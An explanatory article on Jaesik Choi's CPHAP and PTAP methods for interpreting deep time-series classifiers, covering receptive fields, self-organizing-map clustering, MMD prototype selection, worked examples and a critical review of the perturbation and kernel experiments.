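# Jaesik Choi's prototype methods for interpreting deep time-series models

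## Why the inside of a time-series network is hard to read

A time series is a series of measurements in time order, such as the temperature a furnace sensor records every minute. Deep neural networks, which learn their own rules from large numbers of examples, have become good at classifying and predicting such data. But what they learn is stored in thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Jaesik Choi, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, has worked with students on two linked methods for finding which shapes in a time series a trained network responds to. Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Period (CPHAP), from 2020, groups similar stretches of input and averages them. Prototypes of Temporally Activated Patterns (PTAP), from 2021, picks out real stretches of input as representative examples.

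Since July 2017, Choi has directed the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center, which Korea's science ministry established. He took up the post at UNIST, a university in Ulsan, and moved to KAIST in September 2019. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists him as chief executive, since January 2019, of INEEJI, an industrial AI company he founded. Sohee Cho, Wonjoon Chang and Ginkyeng Lee are his co-authors on the two methods.

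In *Interpretation of Deep Temporal Representations by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Units*, Cho, Lee and Choi (2020) observed that deep networks can make accurate decisions from the growing amount of data that factory sensors, stock databases and wearable health devices produce. They wrote that users in fields that demand transparency still hesitate to rely on those decisions because they cannot inspect the process behind them. A workshop version four months later, *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2020), described this hesitation as a problem in industry. Neither paper cites a survey or a case as evidence of the hesitation, so it is best read as motivation for the research rather than a finding.

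### Classification and forecasting

Networks are used for two main tasks with time series, classification and forecasting. In classification, the network assigns a series to a class. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, define the task as learning a function from a series to a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. For example, one of the data sets in Choi's work holds accelerometer traces of eight simple hand gestures, and the network has to identify the gesture. In forecasting, the network predicts later values of the series, such as the temperature of a furnace an hour from now.

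A W-shaped dip somewhere in an accelerometer trace may be enough to identify a gesture, in which case a classifier can ignore the trace's overall level and the dip's exact timing. A forecaster usually can't ignore either. The same bump in a furnace's temperature calls for a different prediction if the furnace was 30 degrees hotter to begin with, or if the bump came five hours ago instead of five minutes ago. A catalogue of shapes could therefore explain much of what a classifier does, but rather less of what a forecaster does. Choi and his students built and tested both of their methods on classifiers.

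Forecasting models also need explaining, but researchers have been slow to look inside them. According to *TSAE* (2026), the most widely used methods still explain forecasts in terms of the input, for instance by marking which past readings mattered. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) states that, before that work, the internal representations of large pretrained forecasting models, some already used in production, were "entirely unexamined from a mechanistic perspective."

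### Inside a temporal CNN

Choi's methods apply to one family of networks, temporal convolutional neural networks (temporal CNNs). The basic part is the filter, a short list of learned weights that slides along the series. At each position the network multiplies the readings under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. For a filter 15 steps long, the output at position *i* is

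$$a[i] = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_{s=-7}^{7} w[s]\, x[i+s]\right)$$

where *x* is the series, *w* the weights and *b* the constant. If the weights are high in the middle and negative at the ends, the output is large wherever the series has a bump of about that width, and near zero where the series is flat.

A channel is the row of outputs that one filter produces along the time axis. Each element of the row is a node and belongs to one position in time. Other authors often call a whole channel a "unit". A layer has many channels, and the next layer's filters slide over those channels instead of the raw readings.

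A node's receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect it. If two active nodes in the same channel have 15-step receptive fields centred on steps 40 and 44, those fields run from step 33 to step 47 and from step 37 to step 51. Together they cover a subsequence of 19 steps, from step 33 to step 51. In this way, an investigator can trace activity inside the network back to a piece of the original series that a person can look at.

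Receptive fields grow with depth. When filters move one step at a time, each new layer adds its filter length minus one to the field. Cho and colleagues examined a nine-layer network whose filters were 15, 11 and 9 steps long, a sequence repeated three times. Its receptive fields grew from 15 steps in the first layer to 25 in the second, 33 in the third and 97 in the ninth. The input series, smartphone recordings of human movement, were only 128 steps long, so the field of a node in the last layer covered about three quarters of the series. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring nodes into one, widen the fields faster still. A receptive field includes everything that could have influenced a node, but a sharp drop over ten of those 97 steps may account for nearly all of the node's activation.

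Recurrent networks, the main alternative to CNNs when this work began, process a series one step at a time and feed their own state back in. In the workshop paper, Cho and colleagues prefer CNNs because CNN-based models had performed very well on time series with continuous values, and because the loops in a recurrent network make it hard to isolate the role of any one hidden unit.

### What earlier tools show

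Several methods for explaining neural networks existed by 2020. Most came from work on images, and each is less useful when applied to time series.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the score that a classifier gives an image and divide it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. In the basic rule, a node divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a node has a relevance of 8, and its two inputs added 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 6 and 2. A pixel's final score is evidence for the class if positive and against it if negative. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that more than one way of dividing the score can satisfy. The central constraint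 is that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, and they show with a simple counterexample that satisfying it does not guarantee a sensible explanation.

LRP runs easily on a temporal CNN, with time steps in place of pixels, but the result is hard to read. Viewers can see that high-scoring pixels in a photograph form an ear or a wheel, but in a sensor trace they have to guess which high-scoring moments belong together and what shape they form. Cho and colleagues raise this objection in the April preprint. They also object that the scores come with no measure of certainty, and that an explanation starting from the final output mixes the contributions of all the channels. They tried starting LRP from a single channel instead, which avoids the mixing but still gives one score per time step. *CoLaX* (2026) describes a wider shift in the field since then, as models have grown, from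 scores for single points to explanations based on subsequences or dynamical patterns.

Class Activation Mapping highlights regions. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised it for image networks with a particular ending, in which the network averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Because the class score is just a sum, one can undo the averaging and ask how much each position contributed. For a time series, the map for class *c* at time *t* is

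$$M_c(t) = \sum_k w_k^c\, a_k(t)$$

where $a_k(t)$ is the activation of channel *k* at that time and $w_k^c$ is the weight that links the channel to the class. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (2016) carried the technique over to time series in this form.

The map gives a continuous region, which is easier to read than separate points. But it covers only the last convolutional layer, and the sum over *k* merges the channels, so the map cannot separate a channel that responds to a rise from one that responds to the fall after it. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt standard image networks with the final layers the method requires, classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points in most cases. They note that the technique extends to regression, where the output is a number rather than a class.

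*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to the question Choi's group asked, because it describes individual channels. Bau and colleagues used a large collection of images in which people had outlined and named objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection, and marked the places in every image where it went above that level. They then scored the channel on each concept by dividing the area where the marked and outlined regions overlap by the total area that either one covers. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. Results of this kind are easy to understand. For example, Bau and colleagues cite earlier work on an image network with a channel that detects bicycle wheels.

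The method depends on the labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel scores badly if it responds to something that people would recognise but nobody has labelled in the collection. Even with images, the labels worked less well for simple visual features. Among channels that human raters had found interpretable, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the deepest convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where colours and textures dominate. The raters also agreed with one another most often in the deepest layer, which suggests that people find it easier to agree on a name for an object than for a shape or texture. Patterns in a sensor trace are more like shapes and textures than objects.

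Most time series have no labelled segments. Chang (2024), in *Understanding Learned Representations in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, illustrates the problem with two pictures. In one, a network classifies a photograph as a bicycle because of the wheels. The other shows a time series with one stretch marked and the caption "What is it?" Some fields have names for such segments, as cardiology does for the parts of a heartbeat, but a bump in the pressure reading of an industrial boiler usually has no name. Hiring experts to label these segments would be expensive, and Chang adds that the categories people choose may not match the ones the network has learned.

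### Prototypes in place of names

A pattern that has no name can still be shown by example. A prototype is a representative example of a group of similar cases. An engineer who sees three typical stretches of furnace data that strongly activate a channel may recognise what they have in common, or at least see that they look nothing like the stretches that activate a neighbouring channel. No one has to label anything beforehand, but someone who knows the process still has to decide what the pattern means.

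Some networks have prototypes built in. *ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) learns a set of prototypes along with the rest of its weights. It compares each prototype with every subsequence of the same length in its internal encoding of a new series, and keeps the closest match for each prototype. A final layer turns the match scores into a class. The explanation is part of the calculation, because the network chooses the class based on how closely subsequences resemble the prototypes. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (2019) describes another network that learns prototypes during training. Its medical motivations include detecting apnea and slow heart rate.

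CPHAP and PTAP instead explain a trained network without changing it, so a company can get explanations without replacing or retraining a working model. But the network doesn't use the prototypes to make its decisions, so they could misrepresent what drives those decisions. Małkus and colleagues warn that explanations added after training may be inaccurate or create misconceptions. How well the prototypes reflect the network's behaviour therefore needs to be tested. The two methods also define prototypes differently. A CPHAP pattern is an average and may not match any stretch of real data, while a PTAP pattern is always taken directly from the data.

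### The three papers

Cho, Lee and Choi introduced CPHAP in a preprint dated 28 April 2020. Chang joined them for the version dated 24 August 2020, written for a workshop on time series at KDD, a major conference on data mining. Choi also gave a tutorial at KDD that month on explaining deep networks, with a focus on time series. Cho, Chang and colleagues (2021) presented PTAP in *Interpreting Internal Activation Patterns in Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Finding Prototypes* at the main KDD conference, which ran online from 14 to 18 August 2021. Cho and Chang contributed equally to that paper. Its code page, OpenXAIProject's *Prototypes of Temporally Activated Patterns*, describes the problem as understanding networks that perform classification, and does not mention forecasting.

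## How the two methods find representative patterns

Both methods find the nodes with the highest activations in a trained temporal CNN and extract the input subsequences that produced those activations. They differ in how they measure similarity and in what they show. CPHAP groups the subsequences by their raw values and then averages them, while PTAP compares them by the network's activations.

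### Finding the active stretches

CPHAP needs a rule for what counts as a high activation. Cho and colleagues run the data through the network, collect all the activations of one channel, and set a threshold that 5% of them exceed. For channel *k* in layer *j*, the threshold *T* satisfies

$$P(a_{j,k} > T_{j,k}) = 0.05$$

Each channel gets its own threshold because an activation of 3 may be routine in one channel and extreme in another. The percentage cut-off is ten times the 0.5% used in *Network Dissection*. It is the same for every channel, so even a channel with no influence on the network's decisions gets a set of patterns.

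The method traces each node above the threshold back to its receptive field. Cho and colleagues define the "Highly Activated Period" as the union of these fields. Taken literally, this definition would produce subsequences of varying length, but the clustering step needs them to be equal. The patterns in the paper always have the length of a single receptive field, which suggests that the clustering takes one receptive field per active node and does not merge fields that overlap. Each layer needs its own clustering because receptive fields differ in length from layer to layer.

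The overlaps can be large. For the UWave hand-gesture data, Cho and colleagues used a smaller network with three convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. A node in the second layer has a receptive field of 102 steps, and the next node's field starts eight steps later. A single bump can therefore enter the clustering several times as slightly shifted copies. According to the appendix, Cho and colleagues remove some overlapping patterns to make their figures clearer, but they do not explain how they choose which ones. The published algorithm has no such step before clustering, so the shifted copies appear to be clustered along with everything else.

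### Grouping and averaging in CPHAP

CPHAP groups the subsequences with a self-organizing map, a clustering method that arranges its groups on a grid. Cho and colleagues use a grid of 8 by 8 cells, which gives 64 groups. Each cell holds a list of numbers as long as one subsequence, random at first. During training, the method takes a subsequence *p*, finds the cell *c* whose list is closest to it, and moves that cell and its neighbours on the grid towards *p*. In the standard form, the update for any cell *m* is

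$$w_m \leftarrow w_m + \eta\, h(m,c)\,(p - w_m)$$

where $w_m$ is the cell's list, $\eta$ is a small step size, and *h* is largest for the closest cell and shrinks with distance on the grid. Because neighbours move together, nearby cells end up with similar shapes.

All the channels of a layer share one map, so they can be compared. In the UWave network, for example, the subsequences that activate channel 1 of the second layer fall into eight of the 64 groups, and those eight lie close together on the grid. Cho and colleagues hoped for this because it suggests that the channel responds to a family of related shapes, though some of the eight may be the same shape at different offsets.

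They also tried clustering with K-means, Gaussian mixture models and K-shape. They preferred the self-organizing map because of its grid and because its group averages seemed to represent their members well. They judged this by looking at the results, and the paper gives no score that ranks the four methods. K-shape might have handled the overlapping copies better, because it was designed for time series and can recognise the same shape when it is shifted or rescaled.

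Once the groups are fixed, a group's pattern is the mean of its members at each time step, and its uncertainty is their variance at that step. On a plot, the pattern is a line and the uncertainty is a shaded band around it. If all members fall steeply at the start and then diverge, the band is narrow on the left and wide on the right. Cho and colleagues describe the uncertainty as "the variance for the posterior probability", but their algorithm computes the ordinary variance of the group's members. The band therefore shows how much the members differ, not the probability that a match is correct.

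### Matching a new input

To explain a new series, an investigator runs it through the network and finds the nodes that exceed the stored thresholds. CPHAP assigns each active node's receptive field to the closest cell on the map and draws that cell's average and band over the new data. The overlay shows where the network responded, which known pattern that part of the series resembles, and where it departs from the pattern.

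Cho and colleagues compared subsequences from test data, which they had not used for clustering, with their assigned patterns. Where a subsequence differed from its pattern, the band tended to be wide, meaning that the training examples had also varied at those points. A difference where the band is narrow would be more unusual.

They suggest that users can tell in this way whether an input is common in the training data or abnormal, which is somewhat overstated. The map always returns a closest cell, even for a shape unlike anything in training, so the user has to judge whether the match is close enough. A narrow band doesn't show that a pattern is common either, because ten nearly identical subsequences produce a narrower band than a thousand varied ones. And if an abnormal stretch activates no channel strongly, CPHAP draws nothing there.

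### Selecting real examples with MMD

PTAP also starts with highly activated nodes and their receptive fields. It then chooses a small set of real subsequences that represents the whole collection. Cho and colleagues used a selection method from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). The PTAP code page lists Kim and colleagues' program as its reference code.

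The method relies on Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of examples are. It needs a kernel *k*, a function that scores how similar two examples are. If *X* is the full collection of *n* examples and *S* the chosen prototypes, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

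The first term is the average similarity within the collection, the second is twice the average similarity between the collection and the prototypes, and the third is the average similarity among the prototypes. The total is zero if the prototypes match the collection perfectly under the chosen kernel.

The first term stays the same whichever prototypes one picks. Minimising MMD therefore amounts to maximising what remains after subtracting the squared MMD from that term:

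$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

A prototype raises the score if it resembles many examples and lowers it if it resembles prototypes already in the set. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, calls the first effect relevancy and the second redundancy.

Kim and colleagues use a greedy search because there are too many possible sets to test them all. The search adds one prototype at a time, always taking the one that gives the highest score at that point. Choosing ten examples from a thousand this way takes fewer than 10,000 evaluations, whereas testing every set would take more than 10²³.

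### A worked example

Suppose four subsequences have the feature vectors *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (1, 0), *c* = (0, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), and similarity is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Then the similarity is 1 between *a* and *b*, 0 between *a* and *c*, 0.6 between *a* and *d*, and 0.8 between *c* and *d*. Each vector has a similarity of 1 with itself.

The similarities of *d* to all four vectors sum to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3, so *d* scores (2/4) × 3 − 1 = 0.5 as a single prototype. This is the highest score in the first round, so the search picks *d*. In the second round, it tries each remaining vector together with *d*.

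| Candidate | Score alone | Score with *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *c* | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| *d* | 0.5 | (already chosen) |

The vectors *a* and *b* tie, and the search takes *a*. The average similarity within the whole collection is 10/16 = 0.625, so the squared MMD is 0.625 − 0.6 = 0.025.

Comparing the means gives the same number in fewer steps. The mean of all four vectors is (0.65, 0.45), and the mean of *a* and *d* is (0.8, 0.4). The squared distance between them is 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.025. This always works with a plain inner product, because MMD is then the distance between the two means. The first prototype is the vector nearest the mean of the collection, and later ones move the prototypes' mean closer to it.

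Matching the mean is a weak requirement. The pair *a* and *c* would also score 0.6, even though *a* and *c* are completely dissimilar while *a* and *d* are fairly alike. Adding *c* as a third prototype would lower the score to about 0.59, even though no other vector in the set points in its direction. In a collection with two separate groups, a stray example halfway between them could match the mean exactly while resembling neither group.

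The example also doesn't meet the conditions Kim and colleagues give for guaranteeing that the greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. One condition, as Jitkrittum sets out, is that the similarity between any two different examples stays below a limit roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number of examples. With a self-similarity of 1, the limit is about 0.012 for four examples and about one billionth for a thousand. The similarity between real subsequences that share a shape will exceed this limit under any useful kernel. The search may still find good prototypes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

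### Why PTAP uses the network's features

Kim and colleagues' method works with different kernels, and a common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x-y\rVert^2\right)$$

which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. *Prototype selection for interpreting decision-making of deep temporal neural networks* (2021), a KAIST master's thesis that Choi supervised, states that this kernel causes problems in grouping time series.

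Timing is one likely cause. The squared distance between a bump (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0) and the same bump one step later, (0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0), is 18, but each is only 9 from a flat line of zeros. A Gaussian kernel on the raw values would therefore give the bump a higher similarity to the flat line than to its shifted copy.

Longer subsequences make the problem worse because the squared distance adds up over every step. If two 100-step subsequences differ by 0.5 at each step, their squared distance is 25, and with γ = 1 their similarity is about one hundred-billionth. When nearly every pair has a similarity close to zero, all candidates get nearly the same score, which leaves little basis for choosing among them. A smaller γ would reduce the effect of length but wouldn't solve the problem of the shifted bump.

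PTAP compares feature vectors computed inside the network. In his 2024 talk, Chang describes a "Temporally Activated Unit", the network's feature vector at one point in time. In a layer with 64 channels, this would be a list of 64 activations. PTAP builds a Gram matrix containing the similarity of each pair of vectors, runs the greedy search on that matrix, and outputs a set of real subsequences. Two bumps that are slightly out of step can still produce similar feature vectors, especially after pooling.

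CPHAP's map groups subsequences by their raw values, and the network only determines which stretches are included. PTAP instead groups subsequences by how the network represents them, so it can put different-looking shapes together and separate similar-looking ones. This makes PTAP's grouping more relevant for understanding the network, though it may be harder to recognise by eye. Chang's criteria for good prototypes are that the subsequences grouped under each one share a coherent pattern and that the prototypes have different shapes from one another.

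A Gram matrix normally holds plain inner products. If PTAP's Gram matrix does too, the selection has the same weakness as the worked example and matches only the average feature vector of the collection. Scaling all the vectors to the same length first would not fix this, since the method would then match the average of the scaled vectors. A Gaussian kernel avoids the problem because it compares whole distributions. Applying one to the feature vectors instead of the raw readings could combine this advantage with the benefits of using features. Replacing a Gaussian kernel on raw values with inner products of features changes both the kernel and its inputs, so an improvement might come from the features alone.

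The matrix also takes a lot of memory, because its size grows with the square of the number of subsequences. OpenXAIProject lists more than a terabyte of memory as a requirement for running the PTAP code locally. It gives no reason, but at eight bytes per entry, a matrix for 350,000 subsequences would take up about a terabyte.

### Reading the role of a channel

A set of patterns for a layer does not yet explain what any one channel contributes to a decision. In 2020, Cho and colleagues approached this by linking channels to classes through the patterns they share. They count how often each pattern *p* activates each channel *u*, and how often it occurs in series of each class *c*. They then multiply the two tables of counts:

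$$F[u,c] = \sum_p N_{\text{channel}}[u,p]\; N_{\text{class}}[p,c]$$

Suppose a W shape activates a channel 30 times and a slope activates it 5 times. If class 6 contains 20 Ws and 2 slopes, the link between the channel and class 6 is 30 × 20 + 5 × 2 = 610. If class 1 contains 1 W and 20 slopes, the channel's link to class 1 is 30 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 130.

In the second layer of the UWave network, Cho and colleagues found a strong link of this kind between channel 10 and class 6 through a W shape, and a similar one between channel 19 and class 4 through a convex shape. They infer that such channels play a major role in recognising the class, but the matrix cannot establish that. It includes neither the weights that connect channels to class scores nor a count of how often each channel is active in series of a given class. A channel could respond to Ws only in class 1 and still get a strong link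 to class 6, because class 6 contains many Ws that activate other channels. Common patterns and large classes also inflate the values in the matrix. A more direct test would be to switch channel 10 off and check whether the network still recognises class 6.

In the KDD paper, Cho and colleagues instead use what they call Value-LRP plots, which plot the values in a prototype against the relevance scores that LRP assigns to them. The scores help narrow down which part of the receptive field mattered. For example, if nearly all the relevance in a long prototype falls on its lowest readings, the channel is probably responding to a trough.

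In 2020, Cho and colleagues treated LRP as a rival method. In PTAP, the prototype supplies the shape that LRP's separate scores lack, and LRP shows which parts of that shape matter. The plots reflect the network's calculation more closely than the channel-class matrix does, but they depend on LRP dividing the relevance sensibly, which its rules do not guarantee. They also show only what activates a channel and do not measure how much that channel affects the final class.

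### Averages and real examples

An average can have a shape that none of its members has. If one subsequence is (0, 4, 0, 0) and another is (0, 0, 4, 0), their average is (0, 2, 2, 0), which has a low, wide bump instead of a sharp peak. A filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1, which responds to sharp peaks, outputs 8 at the peak of either original but no more than 2 anywhere on the average. The CPHAP pattern for this group would be a shape that hardly activates the channel it is supposed to explain.

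Averaging subsequences makes some CPHAP results ambiguous. The method's project page, *Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Nodes*, includes a nine-layer network in which channels in the fourth and fifth layers respond to a W shape, while a channel in the seventh layer detects the same shape as a U. The page attributes this to higher layers' ability to smooth complex patterns. But higher layers also have longer subsequences, which can differ more from one another, so averaging them could turn a W into a U even if the network did no smoothing.

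A real subsequence avoids this problem. An engineer can feed the series it came from back into the network and check how strongly the channel responds. The engineer can also look up when it was recorded, what the other sensors showed, and what the plant was doing at the time.

A single example includes noise and incidental features along with whatever activated the channel, and it doesn't show how much similar cases vary. CPHAP's band shows that variation directly. With PTAP, a user has to compare several members of a group or rely on the relevance scores to separate the essential part of an example from the rest.

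Prototypes also leave out the exceptions. Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough, so their method also selects "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. In a pilot study, four people sorted animal photographs into groups. They were right 75% of the time after seeing prototypes, 87.5% after seeing prototypes and criticisms, and 55% after seeing randomly chosen pictures. Four people are too few to establish how much criticisms help. Cho and colleagues present PTAP as a way to select prototypes, so it could miss a rare shape that activates a channel as strongly as the common ones do.

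## What the experiments tested and found

Cho and colleagues tested numerically whether the stretches of input that CPHAP extracts drive the channel. The rest of their evidence for the method is visual. The main comparison for PTAP is between two ways of measuring similarity.

### Data and networks

Cho and colleagues tested CPHAP on two public data sets. UWave contains accelerometer traces of hand gestures, each 945 readings long, with 3,582 traces for training and 896 for testing. The smartphone data set contains recordings of people's movements, each made up of nine sensor signals of 128 readings, with 7,352 recordings for training and 2,947 for testing.

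The three-layer CNN classified 98.2% of the UWave test traces correctly but only 79.0% of the smartphone recordings. CPHAP shows the patterns a network has learned, whether or not they help it classify correctly, so some of the patterns from the smartphone CNN may contribute to its errors.

For PTAP, OpenXAIProject lists the same two data sets and adds FordA (recordings of engine noise) and StarLightCurves (the brightness of stars over time). The main results come from UWave, a collection of hand gestures, and according to the page, the other data sets gave similar results. Most of the evidence for both methods therefore comes from UWave.

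### The perturbation experiment

The numerical test of CPHAP asks how much a channel's activations change when an investigator damages the input but leaves certain parts intact. Cho and colleagues ran it on the three-layer UWave network. They compared three choices of what to preserve:

- the regions that CPHAP selects for the channel
- the same number of time points, chosen for their high LRP relevance scores
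- nothing at all, a baseline they call "Random"

They then damaged between 20% and 100% of the remaining points by replacing them with random values drawn from Normal(0,3), reversing their signs, or setting them to zero. Next, they ran the damaged series through the network and added up the absolute changes in the channel's activations. A smaller total means the preserved parts mattered more to the channel.

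The table shows how much less the activations changed when Cho and colleagues left CPHAP's regions intact and damaged all the other points. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Damage to the other points | Compared with preserving nothing | Compared with preserving LRP's points |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 12.4 ± 7.4% | 5.1 ± 1.9% |
| Reversed signs | 15.0 ± 9.1% | 2.5 ± 2.9% |
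| Zeros | 21.2 ± 6.9% | −0.4 ± 3.2% |

Preserving CPHAP's regions and using random values everywhere else made the total change about 12% smaller than preserving nothing. For every kind and level of damage tested, CPHAP did better than preserving nothing.

CPHAP's lead over LRP is less consistent. With 20% of the points damaged, CPHAP's regions gave 5% to 6% less change than LRP's points under all three kinds of damage. At 60%, the lead was still 4.9% with random values but only about 0.3% with reversed signs or zeros, where the standard deviations were around 4%. Cho and colleagues conclude that CPHAP can select critical regions better than the other methods. The results support this conclusion for random values, but the methods are often about equal for the other two kinds of damage.

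Cho and colleagues don't specify what the standard deviations cover, but it is probably the variation between channels. If so, an average lead of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2.9% could be reliable even though many channels are exceptions. If the values followed a bell curve, LRP's points would do better in about one channel in five. The appendix mentions one exception, channel 15, where the two methods performed similarly with reversed signs and zeros.

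The way LRP assigns relevance may explain why the type of damage matters. In a network like this one, a reading's relevance is roughly its value multiplied by its influence on the output, so a reading of zero gets no relevance however much influence it has. Suppose a node adds up two readings, 3 and 0, with a weight of 1 each. LRP gives all the relevance to the first reading. If only that reading is preserved and the other is set to zero, the activation stays at 3, but if noise changes the other to 2, the activation rises to 5. CPHAP would have preserved both readings. Preserving LRP's points therefore works well when the other readings are set to zero but badly when noise changes them, which matches the results.

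### What the perturbation result establishes

Part of the result is guaranteed, because a node's activation depends only on its receptive field and CPHAP preserves the entire receptive field of every node above the threshold. Those nodes keep exactly the same activations whatever happens to the rest of the series. All the change comes from nodes below the threshold, some of which were inactive until the noise activated them. This also explains why the percentages are fairly small even though the most active nodes don't change.

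The experiment lacks a baseline that preserves randomly placed stretches of the same total length as CPHAP's regions, which would show how much the choice of region matters. Preserving any stretch of the series protects some nodes, and "Random" preserves nothing, so some of CPHAP's lead over it comes from leaving more of the series intact. CPHAP's regions can be long. A channel in the second layer of the UWave network has roughly 110 nodes, of which five or six exceed the threshold in an average trace. The receptive fields of six neighbouring nodes together cover 142 steps, or 15% of the trace, and they cover more if the nodes are spread out. The comparison with LRP is fairer in this respect because both methods preserve the same number of points.

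The experiment also did not test the clustering. Cho and colleagues preserved the original readings in each region rather than replacing them with the averaged pattern, so the result would be the same if the self-organizing map had grouped the regions badly. The result supports the extraction step, which PTAP shares, but not the patterns that CPHAP shows to users. An investigator could test those patterns by inserting one into a neutral series and checking whether the channel responds as strongly as it does to real members of the pattern's group.

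The experiment also does not measure how the detected patterns affect the network's decision. A channel can respond reliably to a W shape that has no effect on the predicted class. Theissler and colleagues describe a test of other explanation methods in which researchers changed the parts of the series that each method had marked as important and recorded how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The test compared five methods, including LRP, with a random explanation on ten data sets and three kinds of network. No method was clearly best for the CNN or the recurrent network. For a deeper CNN, changing the parts marked by SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution by varying combinations of inputs, caused the largest average drop in accuracy. CPHAP would need a similar test before anyone could claim that its regions explain classifications.

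### The kernel comparison

Chang's slides compare PTAP's Gram matrix with a Gaussian kernel by his two criteria, coherent groups and prototypes with different shapes. The slides show the results in pictures and give no score in the text. One slide labels a group as a coherent M-shape and also carries the label "Mismatch" without explanation. *Prototype selection for interpreting decision-making of deep temporal neural networks* claims in its abstract that the Gram matrix improves the prototypes, but the abstract gives no figure.

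Pictures can show that a group is coherent, but the result depends on who chooses them. A score would be better, but a fair one is hard to find. Measuring coherence by the distance between raw readings would favour the Gaussian kernel, which uses that distance to select prototypes, and using the distance between network features would favour the Gram matrix for the same reason. A neutral score could use a measure of shape that neither kernel uses, such as one that stretches two series in time to find their best match.

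Another option is to test whether the prototypes predict the network's behaviour. An investigator could assign subsequences from new data to their nearest prototypes and check whether the members of each group activate the same channels. This would also somewhat favour the network's features, but it would test something users care about. Adding a third version that uses a Gaussian kernel on the network's features would separate the two changes that PTAP makes at once.

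### Shapes at different depths

The most detailed visual evidence for CPHAP comes from a nine-layer network. *Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Nodes* shows one first-layer channel that detects sharp decreases and another that detects sharp increases. The lowest three layers respond mostly to short local changes, such as small concave shapes. The fourth and fifth layers respond to longer and more complex shapes, and the highest three respond to global changes, such as slow upward trends.

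Some of this progression follows from the network's design. A channel in the first layer has a receptive field of 15 steps, so its pattern cannot show a trend lasting 97 steps. Averaging also tends to make long patterns smoother. An untrained network with random weights would produce the same progression from short patterns to long ones, so running CPHAP on one would show how much of the difference between layers comes from training.

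The two channels in the first layer both have 15-step receptive fields, and their patterns were extracted and averaged in the same way, yet one pattern falls and the other rises. This difference must come from the learned filters. Comparisons within a layer are therefore better evidence about what a network has learned than comparisons between layers.

Cho and colleagues also shortened the filters to 8, 5 and 3 steps, which cut the patterns in the ninth layer from 97 steps to 40, less than a third of a smartphone recording. They recommend longer filters for global trends and shorter ones for data with complex oscillations. This is reasonable advice about what each network can detect, but they base it on the length and appearance of the patterns and don't compare the two networks' accuracy.

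The progression did not appear in one simple UWave trace, where even the fourth and fifth layers showed no complex patterns. This is a useful check on the method, which would be suspect if it found W shapes in every input.

The links between channels and classes are harder to interpret. In the smartphone data, Cho and colleagues found that channels 4, 25, 29, 45 and 54 were often active for two classes, and channels 2, 15, 42 and 57 for another. But two classes had similar profiles across the channels. The network may separate these classes by the strength or timing of the activations, which the counts don't measure, or it may confuse them. A table of the network's errors by class would help show which.

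### The audio demonstration

People can recognise speech far more easily than sensor data, so they can check an explanation of audio data by listening to it. Cho and colleagues applied CPHAP to collections of city sounds and spoken words. In a recording of the word "happy", the period CPHAP selected sounds like "ae", the word's first vowel. The points LRP selected left muted gaps, which could make the result sound unnatural.

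The two selections sound different because one is a continuous stretch of audio and the other is a set of separate points. A continuous stretch would sound natural even if the method had picked the wrong part of the word.

The vowel is more interesting than the smooth sound. If a channel responded to "ae" across many words and speakers, but not to other vowels, that would be good evidence that it had learned a recognisable unit of speech. One recording can't show this. Speech data would suit a larger test because linguists have already named its parts, so an investigator could compare the selected periods with those labels.

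### Beyond the highest activations

CPHAP and PTAP both discard activations below a channel's threshold. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, object to methods that use only the highest activations, because a layer can represent a concept through a combination of channels. A shape might activate one channel strongly and two others moderately, and the moderate activations may distinguish it from other shapes.

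Their alternative summarises each channel's activations in a layer for every input, then groups inputs with similar summaries. They tested it on image networks. When they summarised each channel by its highest activation alone, one group mixed pictures on an artificial white background with pictures that had bright areas. Using the average and spread of each channel's activations separated the white-background pictures best.

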